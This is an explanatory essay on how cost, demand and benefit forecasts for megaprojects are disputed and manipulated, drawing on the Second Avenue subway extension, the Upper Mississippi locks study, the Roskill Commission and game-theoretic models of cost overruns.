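# Contested information and the politics of forecasts in megaproject planning

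## What the forecasts are and why they are disputed

A megaproject is a very large project, such as a railway, dam or power station, that takes years to plan and build, affects many people and commonly costs at least a billion dollars. Governments rely on forecasts when they approve these projects because nobody can observe beforehand what a tunnel will cost, how many people will travel through it or how much they will benefit. The people who commission and supply the forecasts usually have a stake in the decision, and the forecasts' critics often do too.

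The extension of New York's Second Avenue subway is a mild case, and most of the numbers are public. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, is building a second phase from 96th Street to 125th Street in East Harlem, with three new stations. *Governor Hochul Celebrates Groundbreaking for Major Construction Stage of Second Avenue Subway* (2026), an MTA press release from June, gives the budget as $6.968 billion. *Second Avenue Subway Phase 2* (2024), a short profile from the Federal Transit Administration, which is contributing $3.4 billion, lists a total of $7,699.03 million. These figures are usually shortened to $6.9 billion and $7.7 billion, though the first rounds to $7.0 billion.

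In *What is the real cost of NYC's Second Avenue subway extension?*, a column for the news site Gothamist, Guse (2026) traced the difference between the federal and MTA totals to $731 million in financing costs, which are the interest and fees on bonds that the MTA will sell to raise part of its share. This accounts for the whole difference, to the million, so the two agencies agree about everything else. The MTA pays for construction out of its capital budget and for interest out of its yearly operating budget, and it counts only construction in the project's cost. Its spokesman, Tim Minton, likened the federal total to buying a $23,000 car and telling friends it is a $32,000 car because of the loan. Eric Goldwyn, who studies transit costs at New York University, thought the public ought to know about the $731 million.

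Both positions are reasonable, but New York's officials do not stick to one. Governor Kathy Hochul's figure of $16 billion for Gateway, a set of rail tunnels under the Hudson River, includes about $1.4 billion of financing. Minton called the comparison unfair because Gateway has no separate operating budget from which to pay interest. That may be so, but the two headline prices still cover different costs.

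### Cost, demand and benefit

Most approvals rest on forecasts of cost, demand and benefit. For the cost forecast, engineers estimate quantities (metres of tunnel, tonnes of steel, years of labour), price them, and add inflation and a contingency, which is money for problems that nobody can yet specify. For the demand forecast, modellers estimate how many people will use the project, typically from data on where people live and work and how long each route takes. The Federal Transit Administration's *Second Avenue Subway Phase 2* (2022) gives a demand forecast of 111,500 trips a day under 2017 conditions and 123,000 a day in 2035, counting a journey on several trains as one trip. For the benefit forecast, analysts multiply the hours that travellers save by a money value per hour, and add effects such as less crowding or cleaner air. Because these benefits depend on how many people use the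 project, an error in the demand forecast also causes an error in the benefit forecast.

The benefit-cost ratio brings all this together. It is the present value of a project's benefits divided by the present value of its costs:

BCR = [sum of Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [sum of Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down money that arrives later. A ratio above 1 means that benefits exceed costs. A railway with benefits worth $6 billion and costs of $5 billion has a ratio of 1.2. If costs turn out 20% higher and benefits 20% lower, the ratio falls to 4.8 ÷ 6.0, or 0.8, and costs exceed benefits. Economists normally leave interest out of this calculation because discounting already accounts for the cost of using money over time. The MTA's lower figure follows this practice, which is a reasonable basis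 for using it, at least for deciding whether to build.

Not every government decides by the ratio of benefits to costs. The Federal Transit Administration graded the New York extension "medium-high" on a scale that combines the project's merits with the state of the MTA's finances. The European Union, by contrast, requires a cost-benefit analysis from member states that apply for certain subsidies, as Dorren (2021) points out in *Analysis as Therapy*, a study of how officials use such predictions.

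The promoter, the body that wants to build, usually commissions the forecasts from consultants. In New York, the MTA hired a joint venture of the engineering firms WSP and STV as its design consultant. The MTA submits its own estimates to the Federal Transit Administration, which pays a different firm, David Evans and Associates, to check them. Members of Congress, the MTA's board and the buyers of its bonds then rely on the resulting forecasts. The promoter holds the data, which limits how independent the checker can be in practice. When David Evans wrote the agency's *PMOC Comprehensive Monitoring Report* (2025) in August, it had not received the MTA's schedule updates for May, June and July and was still waiting for a complete new cost estimate.

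### Baselines, P50 and P90

Whether a project has gone over budget depends on which estimate is used as the baseline for measuring later error. The usual choice is the estimate in force when the project was formally approved. For the New York extension, the closest equivalent to formal approval came in November 2023, when the federal agency signed its grant agreement. Earlier totals appear in the 2022 profile and in the Federal Transit Administration's *Second Avenue Subway Phase 2* (2021), which repeats a figure from 2019.

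| Date of estimate | With financing | Financing | Without financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $6,390m | $659m | $5,731m |
| January 2022 | $6,949m | $659m | $6,289m |
| November 2023 | $7,699m | $731m | $6,968m |

If the extension ends up costing $8 billion with financing, it will be 4% over the 2023 estimate, 15% over the 2022 estimate and 25% over the 2019 estimate. A defender of the project will use the 2023 estimate, arguing that the earlier ones were for a less developed design. A critic can answer that it is often too late to cancel a project well before anyone formally approves it, so the early estimate was the one that mattered politically. A careful comparison would also remove inflation, because a cost overrun is properly measured as a percentage in constant prices, and these totals are in the dollars of the years when the MTA expects to spend them.

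The estimate rose by almost 11% on either agency's accounting, but the table can make it look unchanged. The figure of $6.9 billion is both the federal total with interest in 2022 and the MTA's total without interest in 2026.

The two conventions date back to the first estimates. Second Avenue Sagas, a blog about the subway, quoted Janno Lieber, then the MTA's head of construction and now its chair, explaining an early version of the gap. He said the federal government saw a $6.2 billion project, and "We view it as $5.7 billion."

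All of these are single figures, but a forecast should be a range. Suppose a consultant runs a cost model of a tunnel 1,000 times, drawing different values each time for ground conditions, wages and delay. In 500 of the runs the tunnel costs $2.0 billion or less, and in 900 it costs $2.6 billion or less. The P50 estimate, which has a 50% chance of not being exceeded, is then $2.0 billion, and the P90 estimate is $2.6 billion. A finance ministry with fifty projects might sensibly budget each one at P50 and expect overruns and savings to offset each other, provided the errors are unbiased and do not all have the same cause. A lender with money in only one tunnel will want P90, so the ministry and the lender can quote costs $600 million apart while accepting the same forecast.

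Either figure reflects only the factors that the modeller thought to vary. According to Dorren, unlikely events cause most delays and overruns, but analysts build their scenarios from likely ones. The New York passenger forecast has the same weakness. In January 2022 the federal agency was still publishing it with 2017 as the "current" year, although the pandemic had begun in between.

### From the model to the press release

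The uncertainty around the cost of the New York extension shrinks as the figure passes from the engineers to the promoter. The engineers' estimate comes with a set of risks, but the promoter, the MTA, needs a single sum for its capital plan. By early 2022 that sum was $6.3 billion.

Federal reviewers then looked at the risks and asked for more contingency. The agency attributed the entire increase between 2019 and 2022, about $558 million, to this request. A further increase followed in March 2023. Gothamist's *Cost of 2nd Avenue Subway extension to East Harlem balloons to $7.7B* (2023) quotes an MTA spokesman as saying that the federal government had added contingency "and we are reviewing it". Adding contingency is a sound response to risk, but it turns a range of possible costs into a single sum within the total, so later readers cannot see the range.

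After the review, decision-makers receive a summary. In a parliamentary system this is the cabinet paper, a few pages from a ministry with a recommendation and often one cost figure. The American counterpart here is the federal project profile. In the 2022 edition, the agency's assessors warned that the MTA's assumptions about tax revenue and operating costs were optimistic compared with recent experience, and they rated the reasonableness of its estimates and financial assumptions "medium-low". They left out their verdict on the construction cost, noting that they would add it once the outside reviewer had reported. The 2024 edition, produced after the grant was signed, gives an opening month of September 2032 and a total cost to the nearest ten thousand dollars, but no ratings, warnings or passenger forecast.

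In a June 2026 press release, the MTA announced a budget of $6.968 billion, an opening "on track" for 2032, 100,000 daily riders and more than $1 billion in savings. It described the main tunnelling contract as "valued at $1.97 billion".

Ten months earlier, the federal reviewer had recorded that the same contract came in 23% above the estimate in the grant agreement. The reviewer put the chance of opening by the agreed date "below the P65 level", that is, under 65%. The MTA's own schedule, with contingency included, put the opening on 10 September 2032, twenty days before the agreed date. This does not show that the press release was wrong. Contingency exists to cover a contract that costs more than estimated, and by June 2026 the MTA was reporting that its utility work would finish early. But the release did not mention the reviewer's recent estimate of the chance of opening on time.

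Forecasts can lose their caveats without anyone lying, because a grant agreement needs a specific sum and press officers write briefly. Researchers disagree about how often such omissions are strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate flattering of figures to win approval, and how much of the pattern is selection bias, in which projects whose forecasts happen to err in their favour are more likely to be chosen.

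### Contested information

De Bruijn and Leijten (2006) argue in *Megaprojects and Contested Information* that more, better and earlier information is too simple a remedy, because so much of the information about large projects is contested. Information is contested when the interested parties do not accept its data, methods or boundaries as settled.

The New York figures can be challenged on their data, method and boundaries. Critics can object that the passenger forecast relies on data from before the pandemic. The MTA and its federal reviewers disagreed about how much contingency to include, which is a question of method. Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic behind the $731 million in interest, but there is disagreement about whether interest should count as part of the project's cost.

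Boundaries also determine which alternatives a project is compared with. In *Decision-making on Mega-projects*, Priemus (2010) drew on work for a Dutch parliamentary inquiry and complained that planners rarely examine alternatives early. Before building a road, for example, they could try to make better use of the existing one or charge drivers for it. Opponents then propose an alternative at the last minute. A project's good benefit-cost ratio is less informative if nobody has calculated the ratio for a cheaper alternative.

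De Bruijn and Leijten's central claim is that the more the main parties' interests diverge, the stronger their incentive to make information more contested and so devalue it. Any forecast contains dozens of choices that a competent modeller could have made differently. When little is at stake, nobody pays to have those choices examined. A town about to lose its houses will pay, as will a contractor about to win a billion dollars of work, and a good expert will always find something to dispute. Priemus describes battles in which each side hires its own experts. He uses the term "contested information" loosely, for lies as well as for information that people interpret differently. The two need to be distinguished because facts can correct a lie but may not resolve a difference of interpretation.

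De Bruijn and Leijten also argued that looking for objective information in these conditions lowers its standing further. If a minister insists on the one true passenger forecast, the promoter has to present a modeller's choices as findings. Opponents need only show that one of these findings was a choice, and they have their own expert, whose different number has an equal claim to objectivity. The minister then has two supposedly objective numbers and can ignore both. A forecast that stated its range and assumptions would probably have survived the same attack. De Bruijn and Leijten expected a better process to produce negotiated knowledge, meaning findings that opponents accept because they agreed beforehand how to produce them.

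A forecast can be very useful to decision makers even when it has very little influence on their choice. Dorren's fieldwork includes a study, costing about €2.5 million, that was meant to compare ways of relieving a congested motorway. Its first phase alone was to fill some 3,000 pages. Most of the civil servants involved could roughly predict the result, since the models' results tend to favour extra lanes and the minister favoured them too. Officials still commission such studies, and the research Dorren reviews suggests they do so because politicians use them to hold decision makers to account and to give people with opposed positions some common ground on which to proceed.

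### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Martens and van Weelden (2014), in *Decision-Making on Transport Infrastructure and Contested Information*, call information contested when both uncertainty and ambiguity are present. Uncertainty is a lack of reliable knowledge about a project and its effects, which research can reduce. Ambiguity means that people hold different and legitimate views of what those effects mean. Martens and van Weelden examined three approaches to contested information and concluded that none had a workable way of dealing with ambiguity.

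A rough test is whether perfect data would end the argument. Minton said there was no guarantee that the MTA would actually pay as much as $731 million in financing, and the MTA's actual payments will eventually settle that point. They will not settle whether interest should be counted in the price.

Many disputes about values are argued as if they were about measurement. Dorren observes that terms such as "nuisance" and "benefits" look like measurements, but somebody had to decide what counts as a nuisance before anyone could measure it. The Sydney Opera House went from a budget of A$7 million to about A$102 million, and Australians treated it as a financial fiasco during construction. It is now a World Heritage Site. The overrun figure has not changed, but whether the building was worth it depends on how much one values music, landmarks and the fame of a city.

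In December 2022 the MTA (2022) announced that its big projects, including the Second Avenue subway, delivered "More Value Per Rider Than Comparable Projects". The Marron Institute's *The Transit Costs Project Is Cited in New York Daily News* quotes a passage that puts the subway's extension at $3.9 billion per mile and calls it the most expensive in the history of the world. Both statements can be true, because one divides by riders and the other by miles. The newspaper used a length of 1.6 miles, the federal agency gives 1.76 and the MTA about 1.5, so the cost per mile ranges from $3.6 billion to $4.2 billion. A survey could settle the length, but the choice between miles and riders depends on whether one is asking if New York builds efficiently or if East Harlem should have a subway at this price.

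## How assumptions inside a forecast change the answer

An analyst can substantially change a benefit-cost ratio without falsifying any data. Most of a project's benefits lie decades ahead, so the analyst has to estimate them from past data by choosing growth rates, prices and an end date. A competent colleague would accept a range of values for most of these.

### The levers

Demand forecasts start from assumed growth in population and income. More people make more trips, and analysts usually value richer people's time more highly, so an optimistic growth rate raises both the number of travellers and the benefit to each. Higher fuel prices push drivers onto trains, which strengthens the case for a railway and weakens the case for a motorway. A toll brings in money from drivers who stay but sends others back to the old road, so a toll bridge's forecast revenue depends heavily on how many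 drivers the modeller expects to leave.

Time savings are often the largest benefit of a transport project. Travel time has no market price, so analysts infer its value from wages or from what people pay for a faster journey. They must also decide whether a commuter's hour is worth as much as a business traveller's, and whether saving sixty people a minute each is worth as much as saving one person an hour.

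The discount rate and the length of the appraisal period determine how much distant benefits count. A benefit of $100 in forty years is worth about $7 today at a discount rate of 7%, and about $31 at 3%. If the appraisal period ends after thirty years, that benefit is not counted at all, even if it comes from a tunnel that will last a century.

A project's estimated benefit is the difference between the forecast future with it and the forecast future without it, so an analyst can also raise the estimate by assuming a worse future without the project. Planners call this the "do nothing" case, a misleading name because people rarely leave a problem alone. A railway company with overcrowded trains would lengthen them, and some passengers would travel at other times. If the modeller leaves out those responses, the estimated benefit of a new line will include relief from crowding that would have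 partly eased anyway.

Forecasts also depend on which effects they include. Analysts of the Lyon-Turin railway, for example, disagree about whether to count the fuel tax that governments lose when lorries leave the road. The choice can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. The Kew Society, a local society in west London, compares two estimates of the net present value (benefits minus costs) of a third Heathrow runway over 60 years in *A Briefing on Building a 3rd Runway at Heathrow. Part 2* (2025). Bottom-up modelling, which adds up separate effects, gave £24.7 billion. A model that traces effects through the whole economy gave £184 billion, without counting environmental and social harm.

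### A worked example

Take an invented road tunnel that costs $2 billion, all of it spent before opening. In its first year it saves drivers 6 million hours, which analysts value at $20 each, so the first year's benefit is $120 million. The benefit then grows by a steady percentage g each year. With a discount rate r and an appraisal of T years, the present value of the benefits is:

PV = $120m × [1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))ᵀ] ÷ (r − g)

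The original appraisal uses a discount rate of 6%, a period of 30 years and growth of 1%. The term in square brackets comes to 0.765, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 15.3. The benefits are therefore worth $1,837 million, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.92, so the tunnel fails. The promoter then asks for three changes.

| Appraisal | Discount rate | Years | Growth | Benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
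| Original | 6% | 30 | 1% | $1,837m | 0.92 |
| Lower discount rate | 4% | 30 | 1% | $2,338m | 1.17 |
| Longer period as well | 4% | 60 | 1% | $3,309m | 1.65 |
| Faster growth as well | 4% | 60 | 2% | $4,129m | 2.06 |

Each change has a decent argument behind it. Finance ministries have used discount rates below 4% and above 6%. Road tunnels can easily last 60 years. A planner gets 2% growth by assuming that traffic and the value of time each rise by 1% a year.

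The changes also compound. Made one at a time, they would raise the ratio from 0.92 to 1.17, 1.13 and 1.03, gains that total 0.57. Together they raise it by 1.15, because the extra decades are worth far more at a low discount rate, and faster growth shows up mostly in those decades. A reviewer who varies one assumption at a time, a common way to test an appraisal, would never see a ratio above 1.2. An opponent could use equally good arguments to reverse the changes and bring the ratio from 2.06 back to 0.92.

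### The Upper Mississippi locks

In 1988 the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs river locks, began to study whether to lengthen several locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Most of the locks there are no more than 600 feet long. A modern towboat pushes fifteen barges in a block nearly 1,200 feet long, so its crew has to split the block, take it through in two halves and rejoin them, which adds 45 minutes to an hour. Much of the cargo is grain bound for export through New Orleans. Longer locks would end the splitting but cost about $1 billion, and Congress pays for such projects only if their benefits exceed their costs.

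Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, led the study's economic work from 1993. The fullest account of what followed is his affidavit, which the U.S. Senate printed in a hearing record. Sweeney was a party to the dispute, but he attached many of the minutes and emails he relied on.

Earlier Corps studies had assumed that shippers would stay on the river however much congestion raised the cost of barges. Sweeney thought this could overstate a project's benefits tenfold, because a farmer facing dearer barges can send grain by rail or sell it to a local ethanol plant or feedlot. His team built a spreadsheet model called ESSENCE in which some of the traffic leaves. The National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), a review that the Defense Department had requested, sets out its central equation:

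Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) ÷ (R − W)]ᴺ

Q₀ is the tonnage that would go by barge at base-year rates, W is the base-year barge rate, y is the barge rate once congestion has raised it, and R is the rate for the next-best alternative. A higher N means that shippers leave the river more readily as costs rise. Suppose barges cost $9 a ton, the alternative costs $15, and congestion raises the barge rate to $10. The fraction (R − y)/(R − W) is then five sixths, and raising it to the power N gives the share of traffic that stays on the river: 69% when N is 2, 76% when N is 1.5, and 80% when N is 1.2. A lower N therefore makes a longer lock worth more, because more traffic stays to queue at the locks.

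Sweeney's team started with an N of 2 for grain, which they derived from geometry. If a river port is surrounded by evenly productive farmland and farmers within a certain distance ship by barge, the port draws grain from a circle. Cheaper barge shipping widens the circle, and its area grows with the square of its radius, which gives the 2. The National Research Council called this reasoning elegant but some of its assumptions unrealistic. The areas served by neighbouring ports overlap, which implies a lower N, and farmers pay a fixed loading charge no matter how near they live.

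With N at 2, the cost of longer locks exceeded the benefit throughout the 50-year study period. Sweeney told his commanders this in April 1998. In June, Major General Phillip Anderson gave a panel control of the economics and made Sweeney its adviser. The panel kept the model and recommended an N of 1.5, at which the longer locks still failed the cost-benefit test. In September, the study's manager, Dudley Hanson, relayed guidance from Major General Russell Fuhrman, the Corps's director of civil works, that the Corps was the government's advocate for inland waterways. Hanson wrote in his email that "the rationale should err on the high side."

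By Sweeney's account, officials changed four assumptions between January and June 1999.

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| N for grain | 2.0, then 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Use of "self-help" without new locks | Over half of lockages at congested locks | 5% at most |
| Contingency in the construction cost | 35% | 25% |
| Savings on repairs to the old locks | None | $7.1 million a year in the five-lock plan |

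When a queue builds up at a lock, a waiting towboat can pull the first half of another crew's barges out, which saves about 20 minutes. This practice, called self-help, belongs in the "do nothing" case. A longer lock saves about 55 minutes, so where crews already help each other, it adds only about 35. With self-help capped at 5%, the longer lock was credited with almost all 55. According to the minutes of the January meeting, one reason for the cap was that self-help might harm the environment without extra mooring places, which the government was not going to provide. Sweeney knew of no analysis behind the 5% figure.

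By November 1999, a plan for five longer locks showed a net benefit of $8.686 million a year, including $7.122 million saved on repairs. A plan for seven showed $11.026 million. The study team then estimated the seven-lock plan's wider environmental cost at $10.5 million a year, which reduced its net benefit to $526,000. Even on the new assumptions, the plans with the highest net benefits delayed construction until at least 2011. Every version also relied on a traffic forecast that was already proving too high. Consultants had expected tonnage at Locks 27, near St. Louis, to grow by 10.5 million tons between 1992 and 1999, but it grew by 1.9 million.

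In February 2000 Sweeney took his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that receives such disclosures from government employees, and the Army's Inspector General investigated. Investigators reported that December that Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district responsible for the study, had personally ordered the change to a key statistic, according to the Associated Press' *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* (2000). They blamed Fuhrman and Anderson for a climate in which officials abandoned objectivity, exonerated six others and alleged no crimes. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reports that they also saw "strong indications" that the whole Corps might be biased towards large construction projects. All three officers denied wrongdoing.

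The Corps began responding before the investigation finished. Its chief, Lieutenant General Joe Ballard, told senators that experts often disagree honestly, that commanders have to choose between them, and that the draft study had not yet been through its public and outside reviews. Mudd, who had retired, was more combative. In a statement reproduced in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002), he called the investigators' report "slanderous drivel". He pointed out that 1.5 was only the middle of the range of 1 to 2 that outside experts had suggested. He had used a survey of Iowa's grain instead. He gave eastern Iowa, nearest the river, an N of 1, central Iowa 1.5 and western Iowa 2, weighted each by the grain it sent to the river, and arrived at 1.2. Richard Manguno, the economist who took over from Sweeney, had declined to go below 1.5, but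 he later said under oath that he could not rule out 1.2.

Sweeney objected that N is an exponent, and that averaging three exponents does not average the three demand curves. McLeod, who edited a magazine about the river, reported the investigators' conclusion that Mudd knew his value was mathematically flawed. Sweeney was right about the mathematics, but the error is small and it weakened the case for the locks. Suppose the three parts of Iowa supplied 70%, 20% and 10% of the river's grain, which gives an average N of 1.2. At the barge rates used above, adding up the three curves gives 80.5% of the grain staying on the river, while putting 1.2 straight into the equation gives 80.3%. The error has the same direction whatever the shares, so long as all the farmers face the same rates. Giving the lowest N to the region that sent the most grain, and then applying one state's average to every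 farm in five states, mattered far more.

The order of events is harder for Mudd to explain. *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), the group that represented Sweeney, quotes the Inspector General's report. Mudd had testified that on 5 May 1999 he joked that the N needed to justify the locks was 1.25. On 13 May he wrote to Anderson that he had "killed" a proposal for two or three more months of model building. On 27 May, according to Sweeney, he told Manguno to use 1.2. Mudd's defence was that he could not have known the final result, because the environmental costs and the best starting date still had to go into the model. The Army's vice chief of staff admonished him but did not formally reprimand him, on the ground that he had believed in his own method. He may well have believed in it, but he could still have gone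 looking for it because he knew roughly what answer he needed.

The National Research Council had meanwhile reviewed the draft study. It praised the theory but advised the Corps not to use the model's current results. The Corps had never checked N against what shippers did. It had matched barge tonnages from 1991 with rates from a single day in September 1994, so nobody could draw a proper demand curve from the data. The forecasts also showed grain exports rising between 1995 and 2000, but corn and wheat exports fell over that period.

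Mudd took the review as vindication, and it did support his complaint that the values 1.5 and 2 lacked evidence. But it undermined the value 1.2 for the same reason. The review also doesn't fit his claim that the model was "hard wired to produce a do-nothing solution", because several of the faults the National Research Council listed made longer locks look better. For instance, grain in the model could leave only through New Orleans, and the rail rates were too high.

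The reviewers had mixed views of the other changes. They found the method for estimating repair savings sensible but wanted new figures. They thought a 25% contingency was probably too low, given that the cost of replacing Lock 26 had risen from a budgeted $350 million to $1.05 billion. They also wanted the Corps to change the "do nothing" case much more than Sweeney had. Scheduling, tradable permits and congestion fees might remove much of the queue, and the National Research Council advised the Corps not to calculate the benefits of longer locks until somebody had studied these measures.

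Sweeney's disclosure discredited one set of numbers but didn't settle whether to expand the locks. The Corps delayed the study to replace its economic forecasts. It later produced a draft for a $5.3 billion expansion, according to PEER's *Corps Violates Its Own Rules on Mississippi Study*. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Army Corps Exaggerates Demand For Longer Mississippi River Locks*, Sweeney still objected that the Corps ignored other places farmers could sell their grain.

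### The Roskill Commission

Outsiders learned how the assumptions about the Mississippi had changed only because an employee disclosed the emails. Thirty years earlier, a British commission had published its calculations and taken evidence on them. The government appointed the commission in 1968, under the judge Eustace Roskill, to decide when London would need a third major airport and where to put it.

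The Roskill Commission compared four sites in detail, including Cublington, a Buckinghamshire village about 45 miles from central London, and Foulness, on the Essex coast, later known as Maplin. According to Roskill's letter in Hansard (1970), the majority recommended Cublington and wanted the first runway open in 1980.

Passengers' travel accounted for the largest difference between the two sites. The historian Duncan Needham describes how the extra time they would spend getting to and from the Essex coast counted against Foulness. For example, if 40 million passengers a year each took half an hour longer, and an hour was worth £1, the penalty would be £20 million a year. Noise and lost countryside affect far fewer people, and analysts find them harder to price. The result therefore depended on a few minutes of estimated journey time and on the value assigned to holidaymakers' time.

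Because the commission had published its calculation, people could dispute it. In a Lords debate, one peer estimated that the drive to Trafalgar Square would take between an hour and a half and two hours from either site (Hansard, 1971). If he was right, most of the penalty for passengers who came by road would disappear, though both he and the commission were guessing about traffic in 1980. Another speaker reported the view of Dr Burns, who directed the planning team for the South East, that cost-benefit techniques were not yet developed enough for a question on a regional scale (Hansard, 1971).

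Colin Buchanan, an urban planner, was the only one of the seven commissioners to dissent. He held that an airport at any inland site would be "an environmental disaster" (quoted in Needham), and he recommended Foulness, which the government later chose. Foulness had come thirteenth on the commission's long list, and according to Needham it reached the short list for detailed comparison only because Buchanan insisted.

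Buchanan gave the countryside more weight than his colleagues did. Peter Self, a professor of public administration at the London School of Economics, rejected the weighing itself in *Nonsense on Stilts* (1970). He argued that money values for things like noise and landscape were largely arbitrary, and that adding them to real construction costs made a political judgement look like a measurement. A defender of the commission can reply that choosing Foulness also puts a price on the Buckinghamshire countryside, equal to the extra cost the government accepts to spare it, and that ministers ought to know that price before deciding. This justifies calculating the extra cost of Foulness, but it gives no reason to treat the cheapest site as the right one.

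Publication helped with the factual part of the dispute, because critics could see that the case against Foulness rested on travel time and could attack the journey estimates directly. But it could not settle how much countryside was worth losing to save half an hour's travel, and many people had decided that without a calculation. A speaker in Hansard (1971) assumed that Cublington was unacceptable "by popular consent", while local authorities around Foulness would welcome an airport. The Treasury sympathised with the commission's choice, but Edward Heath's government picked Foulness in April 1971.

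Maplin remained a difficult site. The government would have had to force airlines to move there from Heathrow, and the new road and rail links would have blighted a large part of south Essex. A Labour government abandoned the scheme in July 1974, and Cublington did not get an airport either. The *Decision and summary* of the Airports Commission, a later inquiry into London's runways, says that ministers pursued Maplin for a time before deciding that the plan was "fundamentally flawed".

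## How clients put pressure on forecasters

Donald Sweeney worked for the agency that wanted the Mississippi locks, so his commanders could take the economic analysis away from him when they disliked his numbers. Most megaproject forecasters work for consulting firms, and their clients rarely need to act so visibly. The client picks the firm, can ask for another run of the model, decides which draft to publish and awards the next contract.

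### Who gains and who pays

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a chain in which each party relies on the next. Taxpayers rely on a central government to spend their money well, the central government relies on local governments to propose good projects, and local governments rely on consultants for the numbers. At each link, the party doing the work knows more than the party relying on it and has slightly different interests. Elections typically come every four years, but a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, so the politicians who promote it have often left office before passenger numbers are known.

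Suppose a city wants a railway that will cost $1 billion and bring its residents benefits worth $600 million. The benefit-cost ratio is 0.6, so the country would lose by building it. But if the central government pays 75% of the cost, the city gets $600 million of benefits for $250 million. The city therefore gains $350 million if a flattering forecast gets the railway approved, and nothing if an honest forecast gets it rejected. Even if the railway goes 30% over budget and the central government pays 75% of the overrun too, the city gains $275 million.

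The consultant's position is similar. Suppose the firm will make a $10 million profit on design work if the railway is approved, and that the chance of approval is 20% with an honest forecast and 70% with a flattering one. The flattering forecast adds $5 million to the firm's expected profit. If the firm has a 10% chance of being penalized for its error ten years later, the penalty would have to be about $90 million to cancel that gain, at a discount rate of 6%. Forecasting firms often do have an interest in later work on the same project. Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, complained of a conflict of interest in firms that sell planning, engineering and construction management to the same client.

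In *A Desire Named Streetcar*, Pickrell (1992) calculated how federal grants changed the choice facing Buffalo, New York, in the 1970s. The table shows four of the 26 options the city considered, with amounts in millions of 1988 dollars a year.

| Option | Full cost | Local share under federal rules | Local share under a fixed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busway | $51m | $40m | $35m |
| Light rail on the street | $67m | $41m | $51m |
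| Light rail in a tunnel | $87m | $45m | $71m |
| Heavy rail in a tunnel | $91m | $46m | $75m |

The most expensive option cost $40 million a year more than the cheapest, but local taxpayers would have paid only $6 million of that. If the city had received a fixed grant to spend as it liked, they would have paid the whole difference. Cities also competed for the federal money, so a city with an honest forecast risked losing its grant to one with a more favorable forecast.

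Pickrell found that federal taxpayers also paid at least two thirds of the cost overrun on six of the eight railways he examined. On four of them, local governments paid 5% or less of the construction cost.

Promoters can also gain from the order in which they release forecasts. In 1978 a draft study for Portland, Oregon, compared eleven ways of improving transit, and within months all four responsible local governments had voted for the most ambitious light railway. The final study, in 1980, raised the estimated construction cost by 22% after adjusting for inflation, nearly doubled the expected operating cost and cut the passenger forecast by nearly a third. None of the four governments publicly discussed whether to reconsider.

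*Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, by the economist Charles Lave (1991), quotes an account by Robert Dunphy of the Urban Land Institute. Planners had originally projected 42,400 daily riders in 1990. Shortly before the line opened, they predicted 17,000 for the first year, and when about 20,000 people came, the local media reported a success. The change was not necessarily a trick, since a first-year forecast should be lower than one for a later year, but the promoters had used the higher forecast to win approval and then celebrated beating the lower one.

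### A signalling game

*Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) models this problem formally. It was prompted by a study of 258 transport projects that found an average cost overrun of 28%. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message that may or may not reveal it. The players in the paper are a contractor and a government, but a city applying for a grant is in much the same position as the contractor.

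Only the contractor knows whether it can build a road for a low price L. The government thinks the probability that it can is γ. The contractor bids L or a higher price H, and the government accepts or rejects the bid. If the government accepts, the contractor's costs are covered and it gains R, a better reputation from winning the work. The government gets a road worth I to it and pays the bid, plus an overrun C if a contractor that can't build the road for L has bid L. If the government rejects the bid, both get nothing.

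If the government takes low bids and rejects high ones, both kinds of contractor bid low, because only a low bid earns R. Game theorists call this pooling. The bid now tells the government nothing about the contractor, so it has to decide on the average:

Expected payoff from accepting = I − L − (1 − γ)C

Suppose the road is worth $1.3 billion, the low bid is $1 billion, and a contractor who can't build it at that price would overrun by $500 million. If 60% of contractors can build it for $1 billion, the government expects to gain $100 million and accepts, although it will lose $200 million in 40% of cases. If only 30% can, the government expects to lose $50 million and should reject every low bid, including those from contractors who could have met the price. When the government can't tell from a low bid whether the contractor can meet it, it can therefore reject good projects as well as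 accept bad ones.

The first of two remedies that Cantarelli and colleagues considered makes the contractor pay a fraction f of any overrun C. A contractor who bids low but cannot deliver at that price then gets R − fC, where R is what it would get if it paid none of the overrun. If the government rejects high bids, this deters a false low bid only when fC is greater than R. With R at $50 million and an overrun of $500 million, the contractor would have to bear more than 10% of the overrun. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that a contractor who bears too much risk may bid unrealistically high or cut quality to save money.

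The second remedy is to check the contractor's past record. Suppose 30% of contractors are able, and the check passes 80% of them and 20% of the unable ones. A government that takes low bids only from contractors who pass expects to gain $44 million per tender. Without the check, it would expect to lose $50 million. But the check also gives contractors a reason to hide their failures.

The game shows that the accuracy of a bid need not depend on the contractor's honesty. It assumes that contractors know whether they are able, but one that wrongly believed it was able would submit the same low bid and leave the government with the same overrun.

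### What forecasters have said

Evidence that people knowingly changed forecasts has to come from inside the firms and agencies. Martin Wachs, a former chair of urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported the best-known early testimony. He concluded in 1989 that deception best explained misleading cost forecasts. In *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy*, which Lave quotes, he wrote that transport planners and consultants had often "cooked" forecasts to win federal money. Consultants told him that success in their business meant adjusting results to suit the client. One defended himself by saying he was less dishonest than some of his rivals.

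Wachs also knew of at least five people who had lost their jobs and been blacklisted from urban planning. Some had objected when told to "revise" a forecast, and others had given newspapers evidence that a forecast had been distorted for political reasons.

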